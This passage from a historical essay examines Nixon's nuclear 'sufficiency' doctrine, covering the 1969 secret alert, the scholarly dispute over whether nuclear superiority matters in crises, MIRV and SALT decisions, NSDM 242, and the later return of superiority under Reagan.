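One man's memory is not enough to establish Soviet policy, and Soviet leaders could have feared an American attack while also wanting superiority. Still, it is hard to imagine that leaders who took the existing American force so seriously would not have responded to a much larger one, so Packard's prediction that they would respond seems sound. His table's assumption that the Soviets would have built no more than the intelligence agencies projected without an American buildup is weaker.

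### Whether the programmed force was sufficient

Five weeks after Packard's memorandum, Nixon adopted the criterion that the United States should not suffer significantly more deaths and industrial damage than the Soviet Union. The programmed force appears at first to fail this test. If the Soviets struck first, 140 million Americans would die, while American retaliation would kill 40 percent of the Soviet population, or roughly 100 million people.

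However, these two numbers come from different calculations. The 40 percent measures prompt deaths from American retaliation, while the 140 million comes from a simulated war in which the Soviets chose their targets to produce the most unfavourable gap. Kissinger's table gives the difference between the two countries' losses in the same war. After a Soviet first strike in 1978, 139 million Americans would die, and Soviet deaths would be 4 million higher. The programmed force met the criterion by this measure, at least for deaths.

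The margin was tiny, and the method did not count American deaths above 142 million, so it could not have shown a much worse result. Smith's report gave a slightly more favorable estimate for mid-1970, shown here in millions.

| | American deaths | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Soviets strike first | 100 | 120 |
| United States strikes first | 110 | 100 |

Whether 10 million extra American deaths in the second case are "significantly more" is a matter of opinion. The report also cautioned that it had assumed attacks on cities, which neither side's real war plan necessarily involved. The officers who prepared the American war plan had told Nixon in February to expect far heavier losses on the American side. The government could therefore have concluded in the same half-year that it passed or failed its own test, depending on which targets the analysts chose.

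The programmed force did better on the crisis criterion. In Kissinger's table, the Soviets would lose 9 million more people by striking first than by striking second. A note to the table called this highly desirable from the American point of view.

The Chiefs had complained that deaths were too narrow a measure, and they won a partial concession. After the National Security Council discussed the review, Nixon ordered a further study, *U.S. Strategic Capabilities*, to consider surviving military forces and other economic assets as well as people and industry. The study was also to test American forces against less than all-out Soviet attacks and against threats greater than the intelligence agencies expected.

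## Whether superiority was worth having: crises, allies and the historians' dispute

Packard's tables measured the value of a nuclear lead by the lives it would save in a war. Nixon cared at least as much about what a lead could do for him in peacetime. It might be worth having if it made Soviet leaders back down in a crisis or kept West Germany from drifting towards Moscow.

Strategists still disagree about whether nuclear superiority is worth having. One school holds that once two countries can each retaliate after any attack, extra weapons bring no benefit, because no margin of advantage makes a nuclear war worth risking. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, calls the opposing view the nuclear competition school. Its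 members think a favourable balance reduces the damage a country expects to suffer in a nuclear war, and so changes how the country behaves long before any war. As the Carnegie Endowment (2023) summarises the argument, the weaker side has more reason to end a crisis early because it would fare worse if the crisis escalated.

### What Nixon believed about Cuba

Nixon privately belonged to the second school. When he told the National Security Council in June 1969 that parity would put the country in a "tough" position in a crisis, he was thinking of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At the meeting on 14 February he had said that a five-to-one advantage gave Kennedy the confidence to face down the Soviets over Cuba, and that "we can't do this today". *The Vietnam War and the Nixon-Kissinger Conception of National Security* (Center, 2007) quotes these remarks from the meeting notes. Nixon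 added that the Soviets used to know how an American president might react, and no longer did. He called flexible response, NATO's plan to meet an attack at its own level before resorting to all-out nuclear war, "baloney".

Kissinger agreed that the danger lay in Soviet confidence, not in a surprise attack on the United States. In August 1971 he told a group of conservatives that Kennedy could be bold because the Soviets had only 75 ICBMs, whereas now they had 1,200. But at the Review Group meeting in May 1969 he had wondered whether 20 percent more American ICBMs would make a president more confident in a crisis. He also could not imagine that anyone would "win" a war in which one side lost 120 million people and the other 90 million. Nobody could say when a member of his staff asked whether 150 million against 80 million would be different.

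Center argues that the fear of parity explains much of Nixon's stubbornness over Vietnam. If the nuclear balance no longer deterred Moscow as well as it once had, America would have to rely more on its reputation for standing firm, and Nixon thought a humiliating defeat would destroy that reputation.

All this reasoning relied on one reading of the Cuban crisis. Preble and Ruiz (2026) attack that reading in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*. They argue that believers in superiority leave out the stronger side's concessions, such as Kennedy's secret promise in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey. They also argue that the leaders who handled nuclear crises found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure.

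This is good evidence about Kennedy, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the decision to withdraw the missiles, and the American nuclear lead could have frightened him even if it gave Kennedy no comfort. The effect of that lead is also hard to separate from the effect of the American advantage in ships, aircraft and troops around Cuba, which would have let Kennedy invade the island without using nuclear weapons.

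### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon soon tried to frighten Moscow with nuclear forces that he no longer considered superior. From 13 to 30 October 1969, the United States secretly raised the readiness of its forces around the world in an operation called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. It involved strategic bombers, aircraft carriers and missile submarines, and the Navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships on their way to Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The operation was meant to be visible to Soviet intelligence but not to the public. The National Security Archive requested General Wheeler's file on the alert in 1994 but did not receive it until 2002.

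Burr and Kimball (2015) think Nixon ordered the alert in place of an attack on North Vietnam. He and Kissinger had warned North Vietnam that it would face "measures of great consequence and force" if it did not make concessions by 1 November. The Navy drew up a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine Haiphong harbour, and Kissinger's staff added bombing. Nixon dropped the plan in October, partly because opponents of the war had called national protests for that month and the next. He meant the alert to worry Soviet leaders enough that they would press North Vietnam to concede.

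Nixon was relying on what he called the madman theory, the idea that an enemy will concede to a president who seems capable of anything. Kissinger told a Pentagon official in 1972 that the method was to push "so many chips into the pot" that the other side thought Nixon might go much further. Nixon had learned the approach from Eisenhower, who believed he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by letting China know that he might use nuclear weapons. When Eisenhower told Johnson this story in 1965, the State Department searched its files and found only vague messages that the Chinese might have read as nuclear threats. Burr and Kimball doubt that those messages much influenced Mao Zedong's decision to end the war.

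The State Department's historians, who had access to the classified files, did not think the documents settled why Nixon ordered the alert. They gave a second possible explanation, that he wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, which had fought border clashes with the Soviet Union that year. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff history, Kissinger had told Nixon on 29 September that Soviet officials were sounding out Americans about a possible air strike on China's nuclear sites. Burr and Kimball have the better case, since the alert followed directly from the failed ultimatum to Hanoi and included ships bound for Haiphong, though it could have served both purposes.

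The 1969 nuclear alert achieved very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes a CIA memorandum of 27 October that reported no sign of acute Soviet concern and no mention of the alert in Soviet or Chinese diplomacy or news media. North Vietnam did not give in, and Nixon turned to a slower policy of withdrawing American troops while strengthening the South Vietnamese army. On 6 November Wheeler complained to Laird that he could not judge the operation's success because nobody had told him its objectives.

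The alert is weak evidence for either side of the dispute over superiority. Critics of superiority can cite it as proof that nuclear threats do not force concessions, and believers can answer that it failed because the United States had lost its lead, as Nixon feared. But a threat works only if the other side knows what it is supposed to do, and if the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could not tell what the alert was for, Soviet analysts would have struggled too.

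### Whoever is Number One

The argument for superiority was always stronger for defending allies, who had reason to doubt the American promise to protect them, than for defending the American homeland. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present* points out that the United States needed protection from invasion less than almost any other country, yet built unusually large and sophisticated nuclear forces. Its most dangerous crises, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, were about issues far short of national survival. It wanted its nuclear weapons to protect its allies, and a second-strike capability might not be enough for that.

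Preble and Ruiz expressly limit their argument to deterring a nuclear attack on a country's own territory. That makes their case easier to defend, but it leaves out the protection of allies, the problem that bothered Nixon most. In February 1969 he had already scoffed at the nuclear umbrella over NATO.

Nixon returned to the problem in November 1970, at a council meeting on NATO. General Andrew Goodpaster, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, reported that the Soviets had been more careful since the Cuban crisis and that Europeans believed in America's power to retaliate. "But Americans are more afraid than previously," Nixon said. He thought that the West Germans would "make a deal with whoever is Number One" and that "we lose leverage as Number Two". According to the State Department minutes, he told his officials never to concede that the Soviet Union was ahead and to stress that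 America's overall strength was "sufficient".

At the same meeting, Kissinger said that even at the height of American superiority, the Europeans had asked for a tangible guarantee and wanted American troops stationed where a Soviet attack seemed most likely. So the nuclear lead that Nixon regretted losing had never been enough by itself to reassure them.

Nixon's own remedy was a NATO army that could hold out for 90 days or more without nuclear weapons, so that a quick victory would not tempt the Soviets. When Packard warned him that this was impossible with lower budgets, Nixon replied, "I know that." He had recently cut conventional forces to spare the nuclear ones.

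The idea that leverage comes from local forces has returned in the debate about Taiwan. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional coercion in nuclear crises, quotes Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, who warned in 2021 that China could use its local superiority to seize the island and leave America's allies with a result too costly and risky to reverse. That danger depends more on the ships and aircraft near Taiwan than on how many warheads each side has.

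### Kissinger's question

On 3 July 1974, after summit talks in Moscow had failed to produce a lasting limit on offensive weapons, a frustrated Kissinger put the sceptics' case to reporters. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked. He also asked what it meant politically, militarily or operationally at existing numbers of weapons, and what anyone could do with it. Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, faced resistance to his preferred terms from Pentagon officials who feared that the Soviet Union was getting ahead.

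In August 1973, less than a year earlier, he had argued the opposite at a council meeting on defence strategy. He said the Soviets were not "building missiles to be nice" and would turn their nuclear umbrella into political power somewhere. Center quotes this from the minutes.

Kissinger could not quite have reconciled the two remarks by saying that a lead is useless in war but still impresses governments that believe in it, because he had also asked what a lead meant politically. In his memoirs he disowned the question, attributing it to fatigue and exasperation rather than analysis. He wrote that the arms race was futile only if both sides maintained the balance, and that if the United States dropped out, later Soviet leaders might work out how to use superiority.

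This concession gives a reason not to let the Soviet Union get far ahead, which was already part of sufficiency as Nixon described it to Congress in 1970. It does not show that the United States would have gained anything by getting far ahead itself.

### Counting crises

Political scientists have compared many crises to avoid relying on the memories of a few statesmen. In January 2013 the journal International Organization published two such studies that seemed to contradict each other.

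In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) began from the theory of brinkmanship, in which neither side would choose nuclear war but each can let the risk of one grow until the other gives way. He argued that superiority matters because a country that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can tolerate more risk.

In a simplified version, a country loses v if it backs down, C if there is a nuclear war, and nothing if the other side backs down first. It does better to stand firm as long as the probability of war is below v/C. Suppose a war would kill 90 million people on one side and 120 million on the other, as in Kissinger's figures, and each government would rather lose 10 million people than back down. The better-armed country will accept a risk of war of up to 11 percent and its rival only about 8 percent, so the rival backs down first.

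A lead can therefore matter even when both sides can retaliate, and Kroenig has found a real gap in the older theory. But if the rival cared 50 percent more about the issue, it would accept a risk of 12.5 percent and win despite its weaker forces. The advantage also shrinks as the two sides' losses converge. Kissinger gave Nixon a projection for 1978 in which a war begun by the Soviet Union would kill 139 million Americans and 143 million Soviets. The United States would then tolerate about 3 percent more risk than its rival, in relative terms, a difference no leader could perceive.

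Kroenig tested his theory on 52 "nuclear crisis dyads", pairs of nuclear-armed states that faced each other in a crisis. He took the crises and their outcomes from the International Crisis Behavior project, a long-established dataset, and compared the sizes of the two arsenals in each pair. States with more nuclear weapons won more often. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2018 book, he reports that superior states were over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals.

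In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help a country make compellent threats, which demand that an opponent do something or stop doing something. In a new dataset of about 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001, nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other countries. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that opponents can doubt a nuclear power's threats because nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory and using them would have severe consequences for the country that did so. They still considered the weapons good for deterrence.

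In a post on the blog The Duck of Minerva, Kroenig (2013) told readers not to trust the paper's data. Almost nothing in the main results predicted success except a show of force during the crisis. He reported that in the online appendix, the challenger's nuclear weapons were associated with failure in 10 of 29 statistical models, and greater conventional power in 7. He thought a dataset in which weakness seemed to help must contain a coding error. One reader replied that she had counted 69 models in the appendix and found the conventional balance statistically significant in only one. Others suggested that weak states pick fights only when they expect to win, though Kroenig said the paper included a check for this.

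Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that a state in the crisis data can "win" without having coerced anybody. It may take what it wants by force, or the crisis may not involve a clear threat. Kroenig's result could then correctly describe who tends to win crises and still provide little evidence about whether nuclear threats work.

CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) points out that both studies could be right. All of Kroenig's cases involve two nuclear powers, but most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's do not. Nuclear threats may generally be hard to believe, but the risk of nuclear war is greater when both sides have nuclear weapons, so the nuclear balance may matter in those cases.

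The samples are also much smaller than they look. Kroenig counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so the 52 observations come from 26 pairings in some twenty crises, several of which involved the same two superpowers. Changing the verdict on a handful of them could alter the result, and some verdicts are matters of judgment, such as whether Cuba was an American victory or a trade. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that an arsenal's survivability mattered most, more than its relative size. That finding would fit Nixon's first criterion well, but they warned against drawing strong conclusions, including their own, from so few cases and from results that change with the choice of model.

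Which side was superior also depends on what is counted. At the end of 1970 the United States was well ahead in warheads but well behind in ICBMs. Advocates of superiority cite the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when Washington put its forces on alert after Moscow threatened to send troops to the Middle East. Judged by warheads, this was a crisis in which the superior power prevailed. But Nixon and Kissinger had been saying for years that the United States no longer had superiority, so superiority can hardly have been the source of their resolve.

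Neither dataset can include the crises that never began because one government considered the nuclear balance and decided against a challenge. If superiority matters mainly by preventing crises in this way, the statistics will not capture its effect, so they can neither prove nor refute Nixon's view.

### What the archives add

Historians who work from declassified records tend to ask what leaders believed, a question they can answer from the documents. In *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012), Francis Gavin found that American leaders paid little attention to academic theories of deterrence. An ISSF roundtable on his work describes their views of the nuclear balance as subjective, intuitive and coloured by ideology. On Gavin's reading, Nixon and Kissinger had a fairly coherent outlook, believing that treaties lasted only as long as they were useful and that success in arms control might even encourage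 Moscow to demand concessions elsewhere.

James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) uses this to explain the whole period. Kennedy and Johnson promised the public superiority while privately doubting that it meant much. Nixon defended sufficiency in public because Congress would not pay for more, but he still believed in superiority. The private remarks above fit Cameron's account closely. John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), adds that some of Nixon's officials, Laird above all, saw SALT as a way to compete. A limit on launchers would stop the Soviet Union where it was building fastest and leave the United States free to use its better technology.

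Accuracy was the most important part of that technology. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving a warhead's average miss improves its chance of destroying a silo as much as making it eight times more powerful. The United States could therefore become better able to destroy Soviet missiles by improving its own missiles' guidance systems, which a count of launchers would not reveal. According to the State Department minutes, Laird told the council in June 1969 that only 40 American missiles, all Titans, could destroy such hardened targets.

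The other hidden advantage was at sea. The Soviet submarines that Packard had thought the United States could not destroy were noisy, and the US Navy became very good at finding them with seabed microphones and following them with its own submarines. In 1978 the American attack submarine Batfish trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 44 days. Austin Long and Brendan Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), and Green again in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), that second-strike forces were more vulnerable than most theorists assumed, and that continuing to compete for advantage was therefore rational. Preble and Ruiz list both works among the scholarship they oppose. They also list the work of Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who warned in 2006 that American primacy might provoke rash moves but defended the pursuit of advantage in 2020.

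Long and Green's evidence weakens the claim that parity made further competition pointless, because a country can lose its ability to retaliate if the other side can find its submarines. The evidence gives less support to Nixon's hopes about crises. An advantage the enemy does not know about cannot frighten him into conceding, and if he learns of it he can start to remove it, as the Soviet Union did by building quieter submarines and keeping more of them close to home. The secret lead would have been most useful in an actual war, and even then a president would have had to trust that the Navy had found every submarine that mattered.

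### Whether parity emboldened Moscow

Nixon and Kissinger expected the Soviet Union to be more aggressive once it had nuclear parity, above all in local conflicts. This prediction can be tested against later events.

Soviet conduct in Africa and Asia supports the view that superiority mattered. In 1975 Moscow armed one side in Angola's civil war and helped Cuba send troops there. It did much the same in Ethiopia in 1977. In December 1979 it invaded Afghanistan, sending its army to fight a large war outside Eastern Europe for the first time since the Second World War. These moves came after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear arms, and some were on a scale it had not attempted before.

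The Soviet Union had taken its greatest risks against the United States when it was far behind in nuclear weapons. Joseph Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Khrushchev threatened the city again from 1958 and put missiles in Cuba in 1962. Berlin was quiet in the 1970s, and the four occupying powers signed an agreement on it in 1971. When the United States put its forces on alert during the Arab-Israeli war in October 1973, the Soviet Union did not send troops to intervene.

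Soviet intervention in Africa also has simpler explanations. Portugal's empire collapsed in 1974 and a revolution overthrew the Ethiopian emperor the same year, so Moscow had openings it had not created. After Vietnam, Congress did not want the country drawn into another distant war, and it cut off American aid to the Angolan factions fighting the Soviet-backed one. A larger American missile force would not have changed any of this.

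Parity may still have made Soviet leaders feel that they had earned the right to act as a global power. Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate SALT, thought that even their missile programme was ambiguous. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of a biography of him, reports that he believed it could be read as an attempt to overtake the United States in numbers and then stop at parity, or as a bid for superiority.

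The prediction was least accurate in Europe, where Nixon had most feared the effects of losing the American lead. Kissinger had warned him before the 1970 NATO meeting that Western Europe might undergo a gradual "neutralization" if the alliance did not rebuild its strategy and its conventional forces. West Germany improved its relations with Moscow, but it stayed in NATO, and in December 1979 it agreed to host new American nuclear missiles.

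## Whether the change was real and whether it lasted

Nixon privately missed nuclear superiority, and he may have changed only the vocabulary of American policy in 1969. Poole comes close to that view, calling sufficiency "old wine in a new bottle". He argues that the strategy cannot have changed much, because the administration kept Johnson's weapons programme without significant change and the nuclear war plan stayed basically the same.

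### The same missiles and the same war plan

The table compares two plans for mid-1975. The Joint Chiefs drew up the first before Nixon's review, when they were openly aiming for superiority. Nixon's Pentagon had settled on the second by January 1970, seven months after he adopted the four criteria. Both count only submarines on line.

| Planned for mid-1975 | Joint Chiefs | Nixon's Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
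| B-52 bombers | 255 | 390 |
| FB-111 bombers | 210 | 66 |
| Titan II missiles | 45 | 45 |
| Minuteman II missiles | 434 | 430 |
| Minuteman III missiles | 560 | 564 |
| **All ICBMs** | **1,039** | **1,039** |
| Polaris missiles | 96 | – |
| Poseidon missiles | 400 | 384 |

The ICBM totals are identical, and the bomber totals differ by nine, although Nixon's bombers were older. The Chiefs disagreed with him mainly about missile defence and about weapons for later in the decade. Johnson's last plan was also very similar. It would have put 150 Minuteman IIIs in silos by mid-1971, while Nixon's called for 110, so Nixon was introducing MIRVs a little more slowly than Johnson had intended.

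The war plan had changed even less. The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, from a 1973 review of American nuclear policy, shows that the targeting policy still dated from the early 1960s. The policy's objective was to defeat the Soviet Union and end the war on terms favourable to the United States, and planners often measured this by the strategic forces each side would have left. The war plan thus kept a standard very close to relative advantage, which Nixon had left out of his criteria for buying weapons.

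The war plan offered a president five options, and the smallest in recent versions used 2,500 warheads. According to the Pentagon's published count, the whole Soviet strategic force had only 1,800 warheads at the end of 1970.

Poole is right about the continuity, but two governments with the same missiles can disagree about when to stop buying more. The effect of a standard such as sufficiency should therefore appear in the weapons a government decides not to build.

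### What the criteria stopped

In June 1969 Laird chose minimum changes to the existing programme over the build-up the Chiefs wanted. Officials had also offered a third course, holding back new weapons to help the arms talks, for instance by delaying MIRV tests and perhaps shrinking Safeguard.

The programme stayed the same partly because Laird had turned down a build-up. He had also turned down the policy of restraint, which would have been a much sharper break with Johnson. The criteria probably did not decide the matter, since even without them Laird would have been worried, as he was, about Congress, the cost and the talks. But they did give him a respectable reason to say that the existing forces were enough.

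By the following summer, officials were using the criteria in ordinary budget work. The working group that studied possible cuts in August 1970 assessed each one against all four. The full programme met them all, as planners had designed it to. The cut of $600 to $700 million put only the criterion on small or accidental attacks at risk. The $2 billion cut also brought the crisis criterion into question, because fewer Minuteman missiles would be likely to survive, giving the Soviets more incentive to strike first.

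The planners' scores seemed to depend entirely on how many Safeguard sites each cut would leave. That is an odd result for a test of nuclear strength, because no site was operating yet and Congress had funded only two.

Senior officers also learned to argue in terms of sufficiency. The Chiefs warned in May 1970 that Soviet growth would eventually jeopardise their ability to meet the criteria. In August 1971 Moorer told Nixon that the planned defence budget was "just enough for strategic force sufficiency", though he wanted more for accuracy and for command and control. General Westmoreland treated the criteria as an upper limit, and that December he opposed deploying Trident and the new ICBM, arguing that they exceeded what the president's standard required. Neither weapon would have belonged to the Army, so his own service had nothing to lose by his position.

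Nixon cared more about having weapons he could bargain with. After the August meeting he told Kissinger he would like some real added strength, "something that we can negotiate with", and complained that nobody had ever proposed building more Minutemen. In fact General Ryan had asked for 250 more Minuteman IIIs that January, though he may have meant to put them in existing silos. Poole thinks Nixon refused the Chiefs' larger requests because the forces already met the criteria and because he could not see how more weapons would help his diplomacy.

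A study in early 1971 gave him some grounds for confidence. Lieutenant General Arthur Oberbeck, an Army engineer, led a group that examined whether American forces could survive a surprise attack. The Soviets would have to catch the bombers on the ground, pin down the Minuteman missiles, disable the missile-defence radars and disrupt the submarines, all with precise timing. Oberbeck thought that such an attack might never happen, because it required so many independent successes and failure would be catastrophic. If five steps each had an 80 percent chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

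He expected the submarines to remain essentially invulnerable through the mid-1970s. He was more worried about the silos, because the Soviet Union might deploy an accurate SS-9 with MIRVs as early as 1972, although he thought a later date was more likely.

### Why MIRV went ahead

In June 1969 Nixon could still have sought a ban on MIRVs, which would have kept the Soviet Union from putting them on its missiles. Smith's proposed freeze would have stopped both sides from testing them. At the council meeting on 18 June, Nixon asked why the weapon mattered so much. "Forget payload; enough is enough," he said. "Is it because we can hit the additional targets?" Wheeler's reply began with "Targets," according to the State Department minutes.

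Wheeler also opposed a halt to MIRV testing on technical grounds. One Spartan interceptor could destroy all three warheads on the type of missile the Soviets were testing, but no single interceptor could destroy an American MIRV cluster. He was not satisfied with the American tests so far and thought the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs, in which case a halt would leave only the United States with single warheads. Packard added that the Soviets could deploy MIRVs secretly and the Americans could not. When Smith suggested that the United States would see the Soviet tests, Wheeler replied that the Soviets could test on a shorter-range missile.

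The Chiefs also objected to the principle of a ban. According to the State Department minutes of the Review Group's meeting on Smith's freeze, General Allison said that controlling technology was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith answered that arms control would then make no sense, since its purpose was to control technology, and he cited the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Spurgeon Keeny, one of Smith's officials, argued that the freeze would be the most stable agreement on offer because all three parts of the American force were now invulnerable.

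Only Wheeler's reason about missile defence fits the criteria, since American forces had to be able to retaliate through any defences the Soviets built around their cities. Hitting additional targets was a war-fighting aim, and the crisis criterion, taken literally, counted against it.

American negotiators proposed a ban on multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) in Vienna in April 1970, but they attached a demand for on-site inspection that Moscow was very unlikely to accept. The Soviet counter-proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, which suited the Soviets because they were behind. Neither government tried hard to reach a compromise, and the first Minuteman IIIs went on alert that summer.

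MIRV made sufficiency much easier to accept. The United States could multiply its warheads without adding to its 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles. By the late 1970s it had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman IIIs and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. If each remaining missile is counted as one warhead, the total was roughly 7,300 warheads on 1,710 launchers. A president who accepted more Soviet launchers in 1972 could therefore tell worried senators that he was not accepting a smaller American force in every sense.

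The advantage lasted only until the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Smith had warned on 18 June that if both countries had MIRVs in ten years, "we will both be worse off", because Soviet missiles could carry so much more. The Soviets tested their first MIRVs in 1973 and soon began putting them on very large missiles, which gave American critics their best argument against the arms agreements. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more carefully.

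### Limited attacks: from NSSM 64 to NSDM 242

On 8 July 1969, Nixon ordered a follow-up study in National Security Study Memorandum 64, *U.S. Strategic Capabilities*. He wanted it to examine attacks that were less than all-out, which the criteria did not cover. He also wanted to know whether the command system could cope with such attacks and how the criteria should change, and he set a deadline of 1 October.

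Almost four years later, a president still had no options for small nuclear strikes. Nixon had told Congress in 1970 and 1971 that he needed them, but the 1973 working group found that nobody at the national level had taken any steps to provide them. For war planners, this is a more serious charge than Poole's, because the administration had changed its public account of nuclear strategy but left the officers in charge of targeting with instructions from the early 1960s.

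Nixon made his second attempt in February 1973, when he asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to lead a review. Foster's working group finished its report in June and called the 1969 criteria "inadequate or dated". Its members thought the wording was vague, and the 1972 treaty on missile defence had made the criterion on small attacks meaningless because it barred the United States from building a nationwide defence. They also warned that a threat of massive retaliation might now deter only a massive attack on the United States itself.

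The group proposed four kinds of nuclear attack:

- **Major options** were massive strikes on the Soviet Union, China or both.
- **Selected options** were parts of those strikes, aimed at one region or type of military target.
- **Limited options** were smaller still, and planners could prepare them during a crisis.
- **Regional options** used the weapons already in a theatre of war, such as Europe, to stop an invading army.

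The smaller attacks were meant to control escalation. The United States would hit a few targets to deny the enemy a local objective, spare what Soviet leaders valued most, and threaten to destroy that next. It would also avoid the Soviet command system, so that the leaders could see that the attack was limited, restrain their own forces and negotiate.

All this assumed that Soviet leaders would accept only so much loss for whatever they were fighting over. The group admitted that the idea might fail if they were willing to suffer any loss, or had no means to pause and reconsider. It therefore kept the full ability to fight a major war. If escalation got out of control, the United States would attack the Soviet regime, its army and the industries needed for recovery, so that the United States would be as powerful as possible relative to other countries after the war.

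The Joint Chiefs would have recognised that aim. At a White House meeting in June 1972, Kissinger asked for a definition of relative advantage, and Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, speaking for the Chiefs, said he did not know of a specific one. James Schlesinger, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered instead, suggesting that the ability to recover faster would help to deter an opponent. A year later, as secretary of defense, Schlesinger endorsed Foster's report and sent it to Kissinger. Relative advantage had returned as a rule for choosing targets, and using it that way did not require the government to promise a bigger force.

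Nixon approved the new policy on 17 January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242, and the Pentagon issued detailed guidance in April. Payne and Costlow (2023), in *Back to the Future*, argue that Foster's work set the direction for every later administration's policy, including the nuclear targeting directives of Jimmy Carter in 1980 and Ronald Reagan in 1981. Both men want a similar approach today, and they overstate the break with the past. They contrast Foster's ideas with a declared threat to destroy Soviet society, but the actual war plan had already aimed most of its weapons at military forces. Foster's group added options for small attacks and reasons to hold back the large ones.

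NSDM 242 left sufficiency in place and addressed Nixon's complaint that the criteria amounted to massive retaliation. But it undermined his 1971 assurance that American forces would not appear to threaten a disarming attack. Small strikes on military targets required accurate weapons, and in 1974 Schlesinger asked Congress for money to make Minuteman III more accurate and more powerful. Soviet planners could reasonably ask whether the improved missile was meant for limited strikes or for destroying their silos.

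### The Senate asks for equality

The reaction in Congress had started with the agreements Nixon signed in Moscow in May 1972. A treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites. A five-year interim agreement froze missile launchers at the number already built or under construction, which was 1,054 for ICBMs and 656 for submarine missiles on the American side, and 1,618 and 740 on the Soviet side. Neither agreement limited bombers or the number of warheads on a missile.

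The limits allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. Under Nixon's doctrine this gap was acceptable as long as American forces could do what the country needed. But he had already qualified the doctrine in his report to Congress early in 1972, where he wrote that minor imbalances need not drive American programmes, but that the Soviet Union could not be permitted "a significant numerical advantage" in its overall forces.

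Senator Jackson's amendment to the resolution approving the interim agreement asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to "levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to the limits" set for the Soviet Union. The White House accepted the amendment, and the Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972.

Jackson asked only for equality, but this damaged sufficiency more than a demand for superiority might have. Nixon's standard was meant to let the country stop comparing totals. Under Jackson's amendment, negotiators had to compare them again, whether or not a difference had any military use. When Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, met Brezhnev in Vladivostok in November 1974, they agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 missiles could carry MIRVs. The 2,400 ceiling was higher than the number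 the United States then had. Carter and Brezhnev kept to equal limits in the SALT II treaty of 1979.

Equal ceilings had a political advantage because a senator could confirm that they were equal without a computer model of nuclear war. They were less useful for preventing the danger Smith had described, because two countries with 1,320 MIRVed missiles each may still have enough warheads to threaten each other's silos.

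The administration also compensated for the 1972 agreements with new weapons. The Joint Chiefs asked for three "assurances": better intelligence to detect cheating, modernisation and vigorous research, and Laird requested an extra $168 million. The policy of minimum changes had lasted about three years. In 1969 Laird had allowed only design studies for Trident, but by September 1972 the Pentagon planned to start twelve Trident submarines within five years and to have 30 of the new B-1 bombers by mid-1979.

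### The return of superiority

In the mid-1970s the critics worried most about the size of Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, who had resigned from the SALT delegation in 1974, argued in Foreign Affairs in January 1976 that the Soviet Union could use part of its force to destroy American silos and still have the stronger reserve. Later that year Team B, a panel of outside experts the CIA had invited to challenge its estimates, concluded that Moscow was seeking superiority. Nitze and others then founded the Committee on the Present Danger to campaign for higher military spending.

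Reagan took the complaint to voters when he challenged Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976, saying that the United States had become number two in a world where it was dangerous to be "second best". Nixon had feared the same thing in private. Sufficiency had helped presidents avoid the question of who was ahead, but Ford had little to say once Reagan raised it directly.

Reagan lost the Republican nomination in 1976 and won it in 1980. In that year's platform, Republicans promised to close the gap with the Soviets and ultimately reach "the position of military superiority that the American people demand". This went further than the vaguer pledge in their 1968 platform.

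As president, Reagan spent heavily on strategic forces. In October 1981 he announced plans for 100 B-1 bombers, 100 MX missiles with ten warheads each, and a more accurate submarine missile, Trident II. In 1983 he proposed a defence against ballistic missiles, which would have revived the goal of damage limitation that Nixon had dropped. Pentagon guidance from 1982 required American forces to prevail even in a long nuclear war, which was stronger language than the Chiefs had persuaded Laird to adopt.

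Reagan did not come close to restoring the nuclear superiority the United States had in 1962. Congress allowed only 50 MX missiles, and missile defence remained a research programme. The Air Force retired its old Titan missiles, so the country had 1,000 ICBMs when Reagan left office, 54 fewer than when Nixon arrived. Reagan also stayed within the limits of SALT II until late 1986, although he had denounced the treaty and the Senate had never approved it.

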